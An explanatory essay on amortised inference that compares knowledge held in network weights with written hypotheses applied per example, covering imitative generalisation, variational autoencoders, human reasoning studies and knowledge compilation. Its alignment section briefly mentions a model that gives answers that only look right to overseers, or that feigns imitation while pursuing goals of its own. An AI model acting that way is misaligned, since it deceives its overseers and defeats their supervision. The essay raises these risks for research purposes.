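# Amortised inference: learned knowledge in weights versus written hypotheses applied to each example

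## Choosing a written hypothesis by how well it predicts the data

Amortised inference means learning a reusable mapping once, so that each later inference takes little computation. For example, training a neural network takes a lot of computing power, but the trained network can label a new photograph in a fraction of a second without going back to the photographs it learned from. Knowledge can also be written down, as in a field guide to dog breeds or a set of rules for forecasting elections. People can read, dispute and correct a text, which they mostly can't do with a network. But a human or a language model has to read the field guide and apply it again for each photograph.

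This difference in computation matters for proposals in AI alignment (the field of getting AI systems to do what people intend) that search through many written hypotheses and keep whichever predicts the data best. Paul Christiano made one such proposal in 2020, called "learning the prior". Barnes (2021) explained it more simply under a new name in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, drawing on work she did with Christiano at OpenAI.

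### Some terms

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations, and its weights are the numbers in those operations, often billions of them, that training adjusts. A forward pass is one run through the operations from input to output, such as from a photograph to a probability for each breed. Language models do the same with text, which software first splits into tokens, pieces about as long as a short word. Because everything the network has learned is in its weights, a forward pass through a network of a given size takes about the same amount of computation whether training covered ten breeds or two hundred.

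The likelihood of a label is the probability a predictor gave it, and the log likelihood is the natural logarithm of that probability. Logarithms are convenient because the probabilities of independent examples multiply, so their logarithms add. A log likelihood closer to zero is better. If the photograph shows a husky, a predictor that gave "husky" a 90% chance scores about −0.11, and one that gave it 10% scores about −2.30.

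Researchers also use log likelihood to train a network to imitate an expert. *LM-GRASP* (2026), a paper on job scheduling, describes the simplest method, behavioural cloning. The experimenter collects pairs of a situation and the expert's action in it, then adjusts the network's weights to maximise the average log likelihood of the expert's actions.

A prior is the probability someone gives to a hypothesis before looking at the data. Nobody writes down a prior for a neural network, but its architecture and training make it more likely to learn some functions than others. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later commentary on Christiano's idea, treats this tendency as the network's prior.

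### The scheme, step by step

Christiano considers two sets of questions. In the first, D, every question x comes with its correct label y. The second, D*, contains the unlabelled questions that people want answered. For example, D might contain forecasting questions from the last few years, and D* questions about the years to come. The usual approach in machine learning is to fit a network to D and run it on D*, hoping that it generalises.

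If both piles are small, nobody needs a network. A person can study D, learn what there is to learn, and answer D*. If D* is large but D is still small, people can answer a random sample of D*, and a network can learn to predict their answers and do the rest. The hard case is a D with billions of examples, which no person could ever study. Here Christiano puts a text between the data and the person. This hypothesis text, Z, is a few pages of background material that the reader takes as given: some models for extrapolating trends, perhaps, plus a few assumptions and guesses at the important numbers. The procedure then goes like this:

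1. Take a candidate Z and ask people how plausible it is on its face. Train a network to predict their answers, which gives Prior(Z).
2. Show people Z together with a single question x, and ask how probable each label y would be if Z were true. Train a second network, f(y|x,Z), to imitate these answers.
3. Score the candidate by the sum below, alter it, score it again, and keep going until the score stops improving. Since Z keeps changing, people have to keep supplying fresh answers about the current Z, and both networks have to keep learning from them.
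4. Give the winning text, Z*, to people and have them use it to answer a random sample of D*.
5. Train a final network to imitate those answers, and run it on the rest of D*.

The score in the third step, which the search tries to make as large as possible, is

log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y|x,Z), with the sum running over every labelled pair (x, y) in D.

The only training target for f is what a human reader would say about x when given Z, not the correct label, so a fact about the data can improve the score only if it is in Z. For the first two steps, Barnes notes that people are bad at stating the probability of a long document, so they would compare two texts, or two data points, and say which is more likely. The networks would learn from those comparisons.

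*Notes on Learning the Prior* derives the score from Bayes' rule. The probability of Z after seeing D is proportional to the prior probability of Z times the probability of D's labels if Z is true. If the examples are independent, the second term is a product with one factor per example, and taking logarithms turns the whole expression into the sum above. Z* is then the text a person would think most probable if they could take in all of D.

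There is some disagreement about whether the aim is to find a single best text. Christiano wanted Z to express uncertainty, for example by giving a range for how many people one infected person infects. Barnes, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), likewise said she didn't have a point estimate in mind. The commentary argues in reply that in every concrete version of the scheme, it's hard to see how anything except a single most probable text could result. This hardly matters for estimating the computation required, since the sum runs over D either way.

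In a comment on Barnes's post, David Krueger asked why the scheme splits the job into a prior and a likelihood instead of asking the human directly what they conclude from D. Barnes replied that the scheme is for cases where the human can't work through all of D. The human makes judgements about one text, or about one text and one example, and the machine goes through the data.

### Huskies on snow and on grass

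Barnes's example uses dog photographs. The labellers know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart, and no guidebook exists. They have a labelled set D, in which every husky happens to stand on snow. In D*, some huskies stand on grass.

Two rules fit D equally well. One is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf. The other is that a picture with many white pixels in its bottom half shows a husky. A network fitted to D may well learn the second rule, or something close to it, and then misclassify the huskies on grass. A person who has never heard of huskies would still think the first rule far more likely, because breed names tend to refer to dogs rather than to the snow around them.

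In imitative generalisation, Z is the instruction book for the labellers, and the two rules are candidate versions of a page in it. Suppose D has 1,000 photographs, and a labeller using either rule gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 each time. The sum of the log probabilities is then about −105.4 for both rules. If people give the wolf rule a prior of one in a thousand and the snow rule one in a million, the log prior adds −6.9 to the first and −13.8 to the second. The wolf rule scores 6.9 higher, so it is chosen. Labellers using it then label the huskies on grass correctly, and the final network imitates them.

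A weakness of this method is that the prior counts only once, while the sum grows with the data. If the snow rule's readers gave the correct labels in D a probability of 0.91 instead of 0.9, the rule would gain about 11 from the sum and overtake the wolf rule, even if everyone found it implausible. Human judgement therefore decides between rules whose sums are equal or nearly equal. To reject a rule with a steady edge on every example, people would need a prior against it that gets more extreme as D grows.

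On AXRP, Barnes describes a worse candidate of this sort, a text consisting only of an instruction to copy the output of a large neural network. It would predict D very well, but people would again be trusting a black box on D*. They would have to penalise it heavily, and they would also need a readable text that extracts enough structure from the network to beat it. Barnes called this "sort of doable" but very confusing.

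*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) starts from a problem similar to the one with the snow, in models that infer what people want from what they choose. The options usually differ in many ways at once, so the choices alone don't show which difference mattered. The paper's approach is also to put the model's inferences into words that people can edit. When people search for good prompts (written instructions to a language model), something like Prior(Z) can affect the search without any human judge. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) argues that perplexity, a measure of how improbable a wording is under a language model, acts as an effective prior and steers the search towards prompts that are more natural for the task. But this is a prior over wordings, so a fluent sentence about snow would easily score well under it.

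Barnes wants to use this method to supervise models that know more than the people overseeing them. People can only train a model on questions they can answer, and a model trained that way might learn to give the answers that look right to humans, even where it has better information. Under imitative generalisation, the networks only handle questions from the same pool as their training examples, so people can check a sample at any time. A human reader using Z takes the risky step from D to D*. *Notes on Learning the Prior* warns that a network might still develop goals of its own and imitate people only as long as doing so served those goals.

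### How far along the idea is

Barnes wrote that the open questions make imitative generalisation "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". On AXRP a few months later, she said that she and her colleagues had nothing in mind that seemed like it would actually work, only completely impractical versions that would do roughly the right thing. There seems to have been little evidence since then that it works. Biddulph and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, studied a related method that keeps what a model learns in readable instructions. One reader of their post noted the similarity and called imitative generalisation promising in theory but underspecified. The reader knew of no empirical work on it, though this is only one person's impression.

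Much of the difficulty comes from Z being text, and Barnes names three problems. First, the text may be too long for a human to engage with in a practical amount of time. Second, there is no gradient to show which small changes to a paragraph would raise its score, and gradients are what make networks so easy to train. Third, some knowledge may not be expressible in words at any reasonable length. Even for dogs, she thinks, showing someone a few examples probably works much better than explaining what to look for. For protein folding, it's not clear what a helpful text would look like.

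She suggests partial remedies for the first two problems. Other AI systems could help the human navigate a long Z. People could also demonstrate how they would improve a hypothesis, and a network trained to imitate them could guide the search. For the third problem, she suggests adding pictures to the text, or replacing the text with a neural network and written notes on what its parts do. The neural network option is close to Christiano's later view that Z would have to resemble the structure of a trained network.

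### The term that makes it expensive

The score for each candidate Z includes Prior(Z) once and a sum with one term for every labelled example in D. Each term in the sum depends on the whole of Z, so f has to process Z together with each x in D. In Christiano's picture, Z is a few pages of text and D contains billions of examples, so f would process those pages billions of times for each candidate. A network fitted directly to D goes through the same examples, but it only has to process x.

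Humans answer for a sample, and f, trained on those answers, predicts the rest. This spares the humans most of the reading, but Z is still part of f's input every time.

In the comments on Barnes's post, Richard Ngo suggested an alternative that wouldn't need this rereading. It would train one model to predict the future and explain its reasoning, rewarding correct predictions and penalising explanations that sound fishy. People would judge each explanation without having to predict from it. Barnes answered that nothing would force the explanation to match the reasoning behind the predictions, so it might be no guide to how the model behaves on new questions. Her scheme scores a text only by what readers predict when they use it, so it can't drop the repeated application of Z to examples without defeating its purpose.

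Using Z does save work elsewhere. Barnes came to imitative generalisation from debate, a training scheme in which two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. Suppose one debater claims that a certain way of attacking physics problems has worked better in the past. To check this properly, the debaters would have to go through all those past problems, and do so again whenever anyone made a similar claim. With imitative generalisation, she told AXRP, "you just do one pass over all your data" and get an object that can be used in later debates. "One pass" is a simplification, since the search has to score many candidates to find that object, Z*. Once Z* exists, nobody has to go back to D, but Z* must still be applied to each new question until the final network replaces that step.

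Christiano recognised early on that the method has to compete with ordinary training. He wrote that the search for Z "needs to be nearly as easy as optimizing f directly on D". He also wanted the resulting predictions on questions like those in D to be at least as good as a directly fitted model's. If either condition fails, developers have an obvious reason to train the network directly instead of searching for readable text.

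He thought the first condition looked hard to meet. Finding Z* might be much harder than fitting a network, learning an f that can handle any Z might be much harder than learning one that only sees x, and doing both at once might cause further problems. On the second worry, he noted that f only has to be accurate for texts close to the current Z, which may not be much harder than the ordinary problem. *Notes on Learning the Prior* reports that he was fairly hopeful that researchers could solve well-defined machine learning problems like these, as long as a solution exists. These three worries concern the difficulty of learning and leave out the extra computation needed to reread Z. Even if the search for a text took no more steps than ordinary training, each step would still have to process Z with every example it scored.

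## What amortised inference means

Inference is working out how probable something unseen is from what one can see, as a doctor does when diagnosing a disease from its symptoms. Amortising a cost means spreading it over many uses, as a factory spreads the price of a machine over everything the machine makes. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) amortises inference for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with probabilities attached to the links. Its algorithms do much of the computation in advance, so a program can then answer a wide range of questions quickly.

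A Bayesian network of diseases and symptoms is easy to run forwards, by picking a disease at random and then picking the symptoms it would produce. A doctor needs to go backwards, from symptoms to disease. The algorithms in the paper learn these backward steps from samples, so that a program can start with the symptoms and find a likely disease. With enough samples, the learned steps converge on the right probabilities. Until then, the program treats each backward guess as a proposal, which it accepts or rejects by checking it against the original network. A badly learned step therefore mostly wastes time, because the check still rejects poor guesses.

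The idea behind amortised inference predates the name, as programmers have stored the results of earlier computations for reuse since at least the 1960s. Dasgupta (2019), in *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, names the Helmholtz machine, a neural network design from the 1990s, as the classic example in machine learning. It trained one model to infer causes from data, using samples from another model that generated data from causes.

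Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, contrast amortised inference with "memoryless" algorithms, which need as much computation for a repeated question as for a new one. Their example is a well-known picture of a dalmatian that most people struggle to make out. Once someone has found the dog, they see it immediately from then on. Exact repeats are rare in real life, though, so the harder problem is reusing old inferences for questions that are only similar.

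### One search per example, or one mapping for all of them

The variational autoencoder, which dates from 2014, is the standard modern case. Let x be an image of a handwritten digit and z a short list of numbers describing what produced it, such as the slant of the writing and the thickness of the pen. This small z belongs to a single image, unlike the hypothesis text Z, which covers a whole dataset. A generative model gives a probability p(z) for each list of numbers and a probability p(x|z) for the image each list would produce. Inference goes from the image back to the numbers:

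p(z|x) = p(x,z) / p(x), where p(x) = ∫ p(x,z) dz.

The integral covers every possible z, so it's usually too big to compute. Variational inference replaces the exact answer with a simple approximation q(z), most often a separate bell curve for each number in z. Write λ for the means and variances of these curves. The best λ for an image is the one that maximises

L(λ; x) = E[log p(x,z) − log q(z; λ)],

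where E is the average over values of z drawn from q. This quantity has a useful relation to the log likelihood of the image:

log p(x) = L(λ; x) + KL(q(z; λ) ‖ p(z|x)).

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the approximation is from the exact answer, and it is never negative. Since log p(x) doesn't depend on λ, changing λ to raise L lowers the divergence by the same amount.

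Without amortisation, a program searches for the best λ separately for every x. Amortised inference instead trains one inference network g, with weights φ, that takes any x and outputs a λ. Training chooses φ to maximise the sum of L(g(x; φ); x) over all the images. *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference* (2019) describes the network as learning the mapping from each example to the solution that a separate search for that example would have found. The program then needs only one forward pass to get λ for a new image.

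The settings in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) give an idea of how much this saves. The z had 50 numbers, so each image needs 50 means and 50 variances, which comes to 6 million values for 60,000 training images. The inference network for these images had about 217,000 weights. When Cremer and colleagues ran a separate search for each image, they checked its progress every 100 steps and stopped only after ten checks without improvement, so each search took roughly a thousand steps or more. This took so much computation that they did it for only 1,000 images from each of two datasets and 100 from a third.

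### The amortisation gap

A network with 217,000 weights can't be expected to reproduce 6 million separately tuned values exactly. The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost because of this. If q* is the best approximation that a separate search can find for x, and q is the one the network outputs, the total shortfall splits into two parts:

log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q*]) + (L[q*] − L[q]).

The first bracket is the approximation gap. It remains no matter how long the search runs, because the exact answer may not have the shape of a bell curve. The second bracket is the amortisation gap. *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (2021) states that one must expect some amortisation gap whenever a network does the inference.

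Cremer and colleagues measured both gaps on three sets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothes) and a simplified version of CIFAR-10 (colour photographs). They trained an autoencoder on each set, then ran the separate search on a sample of training images and compared the result with the network's output. The table shows their results for the bell-curve approximation, measured in nats, the unit of natural log likelihood. The final column divides the amortisation gap by the number of binary values in an image (784 for the first two datasets and 3,072 for the third), because bigger images tend to have bigger gaps.

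| Images | Approximation gap | Amortisation gap | Amortisation gap per binary value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.43 | 1.34 | 0.0017 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.06 | 4.22 | 0.0054 |
| Simplified CIFAR-10 | 14.75 | 37.47 | 0.0122 |

A gap of 1.34 nats lowers the bound on an image's probability by a factor of about 3.8. Amortisation accounts for roughly half the total loss on the digits and almost three quarters on the photographs. The gap also grows with the difficulty of the images after adjusting for their size. If anything, these figures are too low, because the network would look better than it is if a separate search stopped early.

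The size of the inference network strongly affects the amortisation gap. Widening its layers from 200 units to 500 cut the gap from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on the digits and from 4.22 to 3.09 on the clothes. In another test, Cremer and colleagues kept a trained generative model of the digits but replaced its inference network with a newly trained one that had no hidden layers and could do little more than take weighted sums of the pixels. The gap with this network was 43.22 nats.

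But a bigger inference network isn't always better on new images. In every model tracked over training, the inference network overfitted more than the generative model did, and the enlarged network lost much of its advantage on images it hadn't trained on. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) goes further, arguing that too flexible an inference network hurts generalisation and that its flexibility should be limited.

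Another option is to start from the network's answer and search from there, which *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) lists among the ways of closing the gap. *Hybrid predictive coding*, a later paper on models of perception, provides some evidence on how much searching is left to do. It combines a fast network with a slower step-by-step correction and counts the steps until the remaining error falls below a fixed threshold. The count fell as training continued, and by the end the model reached its final accuracy with no correction steps. This is encouraging, but it doesn't repeat the 2018 measurement, because the threshold was arbitrary and a count of steps doesn't give the loss in nats.

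### Do people amortise?

Psychologists have looked for the same trade-off in human reasoning. Gershman and Goodman showed 146 online participants a small military hierarchy in which an enemy was trying to bribe the officers. The general at the top defects with probability 0.5. Every other officer defects with probability 0.7 if their superior does, and 0.3 if their superior stays loyal. On each trial, participants learned what some of the officers had done and guessed what another had done.

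One question was whether a middle-ranking officer had defected, given what their two subordinates had done. A harder question was whether the general had defected, given what the same two subordinates and one more officer had done. If both subordinates defected, the probability that the middle-ranking officer did too is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. Someone who has already worked this out can start from 0.84 when answering the question about the general. If the extra officer also defected, the probability that the general did is about 0.80.

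Half of the participants got the easier question first, and half got it last. Gershman and Goodman used each person's answer to the easier question to predict what they would say about the general if they were reusing it. These predictions correlated with the actual answers when the easier question came first (r = 0.28), but not when it came last (r = −0.11, which could easily be chance). In a second experiment, people gave quick answers without confidence ratings. They answered the harder question faster than a similar one that offered nothing to reuse, but only when the easier question came first. So people seem to reuse inferences, but the effects are fairly weak, and a correlation of 0.28 explains only about 8% of the variation in answers.

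*Remembrance of Inferences Past*, by Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, looked at whether errors carry over too, using a task detailed in Dasgupta's thesis. Participants imagined that a friend was looking at a photo and had mentioned a table. They estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that the photo also contained something beginning with C. Some saw the plain question. Others saw "a chair, a computer, a curtain, or any other object" beginning with C, or the same wording with a cannon, a cow and a canoe. The correct answer is the same for all three versions, but the average answers across all the items were 50, 59 and 31 respectively.

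Everyone then immediately answered the same second question, such as how likely it was that the photo contained something beginning with C or R. The average answer was 57 among people who had just seen the plain version and 46 among those who had seen the strange examples, so the bias from the first question had carried over into the second. The opposite bias, from the typical examples, was much weaker the second time (58 against 57), and its statistical significance depended on the test used.

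The next experiment tested whether people store every possibility they had thought of or only the number they arrived at. Simulations in *Amortized Hypothesis Generation* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2017) had predicted that distracting people during the second question would strengthen the carry-over if they store the possibilities, while distracting them during the first would strengthen it if they store only the number. As the distraction, 80 participants had to remember three digits during one question or the other. The carry-over was stronger when the distraction came during the first question (an effect size of 0.8, against 0.56). This suggests that people keep a summary, which takes less memory but is less useful for other questions. A hypothesis text is also a summary, and has the same drawback if it leaves out something that a later question needs.

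A third experiment changed the first object as well. Someone who had answered about a photo with a rug might next get one with a curtain, or one with a car. One of the two biases carried over to the similar object and not to the dissimilar one, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07), so it's not clear how selective people are about what they reuse.

*A theory of learning to infer* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) addresses the difference between common and rare questions, which none of these experiments compared. Psychologists had found that people sometimes give too little weight to prior probabilities and sometimes too little to new evidence, which is puzzling if one general method of reasoning produces both errors. The paper proposes that the brain has something like an inference network with limited capacity, tuned to be right on average over the questions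 a person meets. Such a network should be more accurate on common questions than on rare ones. In a new experiment, the researchers could control which error people made by changing the mix of questions.

A toy example shows why a limited mapping behaves like this. Suppose the correct answers for x = 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 4 and 9, and the mapping has to be a straight line. If almost all the questions are about x = 1 and x = 2, the best line fits those two answers almost exactly and gives about 7 for x = 3 instead of 9. A separate calculation for each x could still give 9, however rarely x = 3 came up.

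Dasgupta also cites research in which simple rules of thumb described law-enforcement experts' decisions better than a full weighing of the relevant factors did, while the reverse was true for laypeople. She treats this as preliminary evidence that experience produces such shortcuts. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* suggests that it makes sense to use a fast mapping for common inferences and slower step-by-step inference for new or ambiguous cases.

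The learned likelihood model f in imitative generalisation probably has the same weakness. It trains on human answers to questions from D, and most of those questions will be of common kinds. If a paragraph of Z matters only for one rare breed of dog, f could get the effect of that paragraph wrong and still imitate people very well on average.

### Finding, reading and applying a hypothesis

When the learned knowledge is a text, using it involves three separate kinds of work. Someone has to find Z from D, and a reader has to read Z and then apply it to each x.

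Suppose an expert spends 200 hours studying labelled photographs and writing a guide to dog breeds. A labeller needs an hour to read the guide and then 20 seconds to apply it to each photograph. For 1,000 photographs, a labeller who remembers the guide spends an hour reading and about 5.6 hours labelling. A labeller who forgot everything after each photograph would spend 1,000 hours reading and the same 5.6 hours labelling. In Gershman and Goodman's terms, the second labeller is memoryless with respect to the guide, as is a language model that processes the whole guide again with every question.

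Even the forgetful labeller gets a lot out of the guide. Without it, they would have to go back to the original photographs and spend 200 hours on them for each new one. Z is therefore already a form of amortisation, because someone studies D once and every later reader benefits. Probability theory gives the same result. If D affects the new label only through Z, then

p(y|x,D) = Σ p(Z|D) p(y|x,Z), with the sum running over the possible texts.

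The factor p(Z|D) doesn't contain x, so it only has to be worked out once. Imitative generalisation simplifies this further by keeping only the best text, Z*. The remaining factor, p(y|x,Z), differs for each question.

For a network trained directly on D, training replaces the 200 hours of study, and there's no guide to read. The weights amortise both learning from D and using what was learned, much as a compiler translates a program once, while an interpreter works through its text on every run.

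The learned likelihood model f falls in between, since it amortises people's effort in applying Z but still takes Z as an input. During the search, any computation saved by processing a candidate Z only once is shared across the examples scored with that candidate, and f has to process the next candidate from scratch.

### Why an ordinary classifier is a looser case

People often describe any trained network as performing amortised inference, even a classifier that learned dog breeds from labelled photographs. Dasgupta's thesis explains why this is a looser use of the term, using a distinction between potential knowledge (having the information needed for an answer) and realised knowledge (having worked the answer out). Someone who knows the rules of chess has potential knowledge of the best move in every position, but finding the move may take hours.

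An inference network only has to learn to quickly compute answers that a generative model already specifies. The generative model determines the right answer for every x, even when that answer is very slow to compute. In a variational autoencoder, the two train together, but the generative model remains separate, so researchers can check the network's answers by running a slow search on the model. A dog classifier has no such model, so it learns about dogs and learns to answer quickly at the same time, from the same labels.

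This means the amortisation gap isn't defined for an ordinary classifier. When a classifier misidentifies a husky on grass, there is no slower calculation to compare its answer with. If it learned the snow rule, a slower calculation from the same knowledge would also be wrong.

If the hypothesis Z is written down, an experimenter can give a careful reader Z, one photograph and plenty of time, then compare f's probabilities with the reader's. Any difference is f's error in imitating the reader. If the careful reader gives a wrong label, that points to a problem with Z or with how they applied it.

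The distinction also affects what counts as "the same knowledge in weights" when comparing costs. A classifier trained directly on D may predict the labels as well as Z's readers do but rely on something quite different, as the wolf rule and the snow rule did. To be a fast version of Z itself, the network has to learn from the answers of readers using Z, and it may lose some accuracy.

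## Interpreting a hypothesis and compiling it

In computing, an interpreter is a program that takes the text of another program together with some input, and carries out the text on that input. A labeller using a guide to dog breeds does much the same job. Write I(Z, x) for the answer an interpreter gives when it applies the hypothesis text Z to the input x. A compiled procedure, I_Z(x), takes only x and has to give the same answers:

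I_Z(x) = I(Z, x) for every x.

The equation leaves open how much work each side takes, and that is where interpreting and compiling differ.

### Specialising a three-line rule

Suppose Z is a rule for sorting the animals in a small zoo:

1. If the animal has feathers, answer "bird".
2. Otherwise, if it has fur, answer "mammal".
3. Otherwise, answer "reptile".

To classify an otter, the interpreter reads line 1, works out that it is about feathers, and checks whether the otter has any. It then reads line 2, works out that it is about fur, checks for that, and answers "mammal". Of the six steps before the answer, only the two checks involve the otter. Reading a line and working out what it means gives the same result for every animal, so a program can do this once, in advance. For each new animal, it then only has to check for feathers and, if there aren't any, for fur.

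Two features have only four combinations, so the program could go further and store the answer for each one:

| Feathers | Fur | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | bird |
| yes | no | bird |
| no | yes | mammal |
| no | no | reptile |

Futamura (1999), in *Partial Evaluation of Computation Process*, a revised version of a paper from 1971, describes a general way to get from the rule to the two checks. Partial evaluation takes a procedure with several inputs, of which some are known already. It carries out every step that needs only the known inputs and leaves the other steps as they are. If the procedure is an interpreter and the known input is a program, the result is a compiled version of that program. Computer scientists call this the first Futamura projection, and Futamura writes it as

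int(s, r) = α(int, s)(r),

where int is the interpreter, s the program, r the data and α the partial evaluator. With Z as the program and x as the data, α(int, s) is I_Z.

Futamura also works out when this is worth doing, using a formula with two inputs, u and v (renamed here):

u × (u × u + u + v + 1) + v × v.

Each evaluation takes three multiplications and four additions. If u is always 1, partial evaluation turns the formula into 1 × (3 + v) + v × v, which takes two of each. This saves one multiplication and two additions per use. But the partial evaluator has to do those three operations as well as rewrite the formula, so it takes more time than it saves if the formula is used only once. It saves time overall once the number of uses exceeds the time partial evaluation takes divided by the time saved per use. If partial evaluation took as long as 30 operations, all equally long, it would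 save time overall from the eleventh use.

Futamura notes that the simplest partial evaluator substitutes the known values without computing anything. It would produce 1 × (1 × 1 + 1 + v + 1) + v × v, which takes only v as input but still needs all seven operations. A language model prompt with Z pasted in and a blank for x works the same way. A developer can wrap the prompt in a function that takes only x, but this compiles nothing if the model still processes all of Z on every call. Whether a procedure is compiled depends on how much work remains for each x, not on how many inputs it takes.

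Partial evaluation can also go on forever. If a loop depends on the unknown input, the partial evaluator may have to generate separate code for each possible number of repetitions. One of the questions Futamura left open was which conditions guarantee that the process stops.

### How large the compiled form can get

A compiled form can be impractically large even when the process stops. The zoo table needs four rows because there are two features. With 30 features it would need about 1.07 billion rows, even if the rule were still only three lines long.

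Researchers in logic study this problem under the name knowledge compilation. They translate a set of statements once, however long that takes, into a format that makes later questions fast to answer. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011; first published in 2002) compares more than a dozen such formats and describes the work of translation as "amortized over all on-line queries".

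A typical question is whether one statement follows from the others, such as whether an animal without fur must lay eggs. If x specifies every feature, checking it against a written formula is quick anyway. Questions are hard when x leaves some features unspecified, because there may be a huge number of ways to fill them in. Most questions people care about are like this, including the forecasting questions in Christiano's example.

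Darwiche and Marquis distinguish formats that people can read and write fairly easily from formats that allow such questions to be answered quickly. A format can be both, but they observe that the most powerful fast formats are unsuitable for people to read or write directly. One popular readable format is a list of conditions that must all hold, each of the form "this or that or that". No fast method exists for answering such questions from these lists unless P = NP, which means that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Few computer scientists believe that P = NP.

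One of the fast formats is the ordered binary decision diagram, a flowchart of yes/no questions in which questions come in the same order along every route. Take the rule that a child is at risk of an inherited disease if both parents carry a faulty copy of the same gene. With 20 such genes, there are 40 questions, one per gene for each parent. A diagram that covers the mother and father for the first gene, then both for the second, and so on, needs 40 boxes.

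Now suppose the diagram covers all the mother's genes before any of the father's. The only record of the answers about the mother is the reader's place in the diagram, so the diagram needs a separate place for every combination of her genes. There are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations, and the whole diagram needs 2,097,150 boxes. The rule in words is still one sentence, and the diagram is still fast to use because no route is longer than 40 questions.

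A better order solves the problem here, but some readable formulas have no ordered diagram of polynomial size in any order. Polynomial size means that the size grows no faster than some fixed power of the formula's length. Other formats are more compact, but Darwiche and Marquis cite a classical result from the 1990s that limits all of them. Unless NP ⊆ P/poly, no method can turn every formula into a polynomial-size data structure that gives the same answers quickly.

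This condition means that for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and for every input length, there is a cheat sheet of moderate size that makes the problem quick to solve. Much of the accepted hierarchy of increasingly hard problems would then collapse, which researchers consider very unlikely. Unless the condition holds, some formulas have no compiled form that is both small and fast, however long the compiling takes.

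This doesn't rule out compiling any particular Z, because it concerns methods that have to work for every formula, and most texts may well be easier than the worst ones. It also assumes exact answers. A neural network trained to imitate a text's readers only has to be right most of the time, so it could be small and fast even for a difficult text, with a loss of accuracy much like the amortisation gap.

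Compiled forms are also harder to change. Someone can add ten conditions to a readable list by writing them down. None of the fast formats on the map allows a program to reliably combine any number of compiled statements in reasonable time. Several allow it to combine two at a time, but the result can grow with every addition. The search for a good Z keeps altering the text, so it would run into this problem constantly.

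### How people compile instructions

Anderson (1982), in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, proposed that people compile instructions through practice. In his theory, a beginner stores instructions as facts and applies them using general problem-solving habits, which he compares to an interpreter treating a computer program as data. This method is flexible but slow, because the person has to retrieve the facts from memory, keep them in mind, and work through many small steps.

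Practice changes this in two ways. Composition merges steps that regularly follow each other into one. Proceduralisation builds the facts into the steps, so the person no longer has to recall them. Anderson's example is dialling Mary's phone number, 432-2815. A beginner uses general rules that work for any number, such as "dial the first digit of the number" and "dial the digit after the one just dialled", and has to keep the number in mind. After enough practice, the person has a single rule that works only for Mary's number: to call Mary, dial 432-2815. Futamura's partial evaluator does the same thing when it specialises an interpreter to one program.

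Anderson followed a student learning a geometry rule about when two triangles are congruent (the same shape and size). On the first problem that needed the rule, the student recited it, lost track, reread it and matched it to the drawing piece by piece, with many long pauses. Four problems later, he picked the same rule, in his words, "right off the top of my head". This is only one student, and he may have learned from a few problems what to expect from the textbook.

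Better evidence comes from experiments in which people memorise a set of letters and then say whether a given letter belongs to it. They take longer when the set is larger, as they would if they were consulting a list. If they practise with the same set for hundreds of trials, its size matters less and less. In Anderson's account, people develop a direct rule for each letter, such as "if it's a J, say yes", and no longer need to keep the list in mind. Similarly, the time a compiled procedure takes shouldn't depend on the length of the original text. Anderson acknowledges that others had already explained these results differently, but he developed his mechanisms to explain how geometry students learn, not to fit the letter experiments.

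Compiling also has risks. In one study, students solved a series of geometry problems by proving that two triangles were congruent. They then used the same method on a problem with a much simpler solution, which students without that practice were more likely to find. Anderson attributes this to the practised sequence taking precedence over the simpler rule. He also suggests that compiling can remove useful checks, such as considering whether a lever is safe to pull. People also occasionally forget a phone number they can still dial, although he thinks this happens because they stop using the stored number, not because compiling erases it.

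He gives a good reason for starting with facts. Suppose someone tells a gullible child, "If you want something, then you can assume it has happened." If the child turned this directly into a procedure, they would never try to achieve anything again. If they stored it as a fact, they would have to apply it using their other habits of thought, which would soon expose it as false. They could then mark the fact as wrong and ignore it, whereas a faulty procedure is much harder to correct. Alignment researchers want Z to be readable for much the same reason.

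In a later version of the theory, Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) applied the idea to worked examples. A learner starts by adapting the solution of a similar problem, but with practice the learner develops general rules and stops going back to the example.

### Lookup tables and readable programs

A complete lookup table is as compiled as a hypothesis can be, because the only work left is finding the right row. The closest format on Darwiche and Marquis's map lists every case in which a statement is true. This format lets a program answer as many kinds of question quickly as any other on the map, but it's one of the least compact. A person can check any single row but couldn't discover the zoo rule by reading a billion of them.

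One can shrink a table by storing only some cases and giving each new case the label of the nearest stored one. *Boolean Nearest Neighbor Language in the Knowledge Compilation Map* (2024) finds that this format answers several kinds of question quickly, but that there is in general no fast way to specialise the table once some features are known. For instance, a zookeeper who learned that none of the animals in a building had fur couldn't easily turn the general table into one for that building. The paper concludes that this limitation makes the format a poor target for knowledge compilation.

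A hypothesis can be both readable and fast to apply when it is written as a short computer program. A programmer could write the zoo rule in a few lines that anyone with a little training can follow, and a computer could run them millions of times a second. Some existing systems for scoring hypotheses translate them into code for this reason. A short program is enough for the zoo because someone has already recorded whether each animal has feathers. If x is a photograph, the program also has to find the feathers, and nobody knows how to write a short, readable program that does this well.

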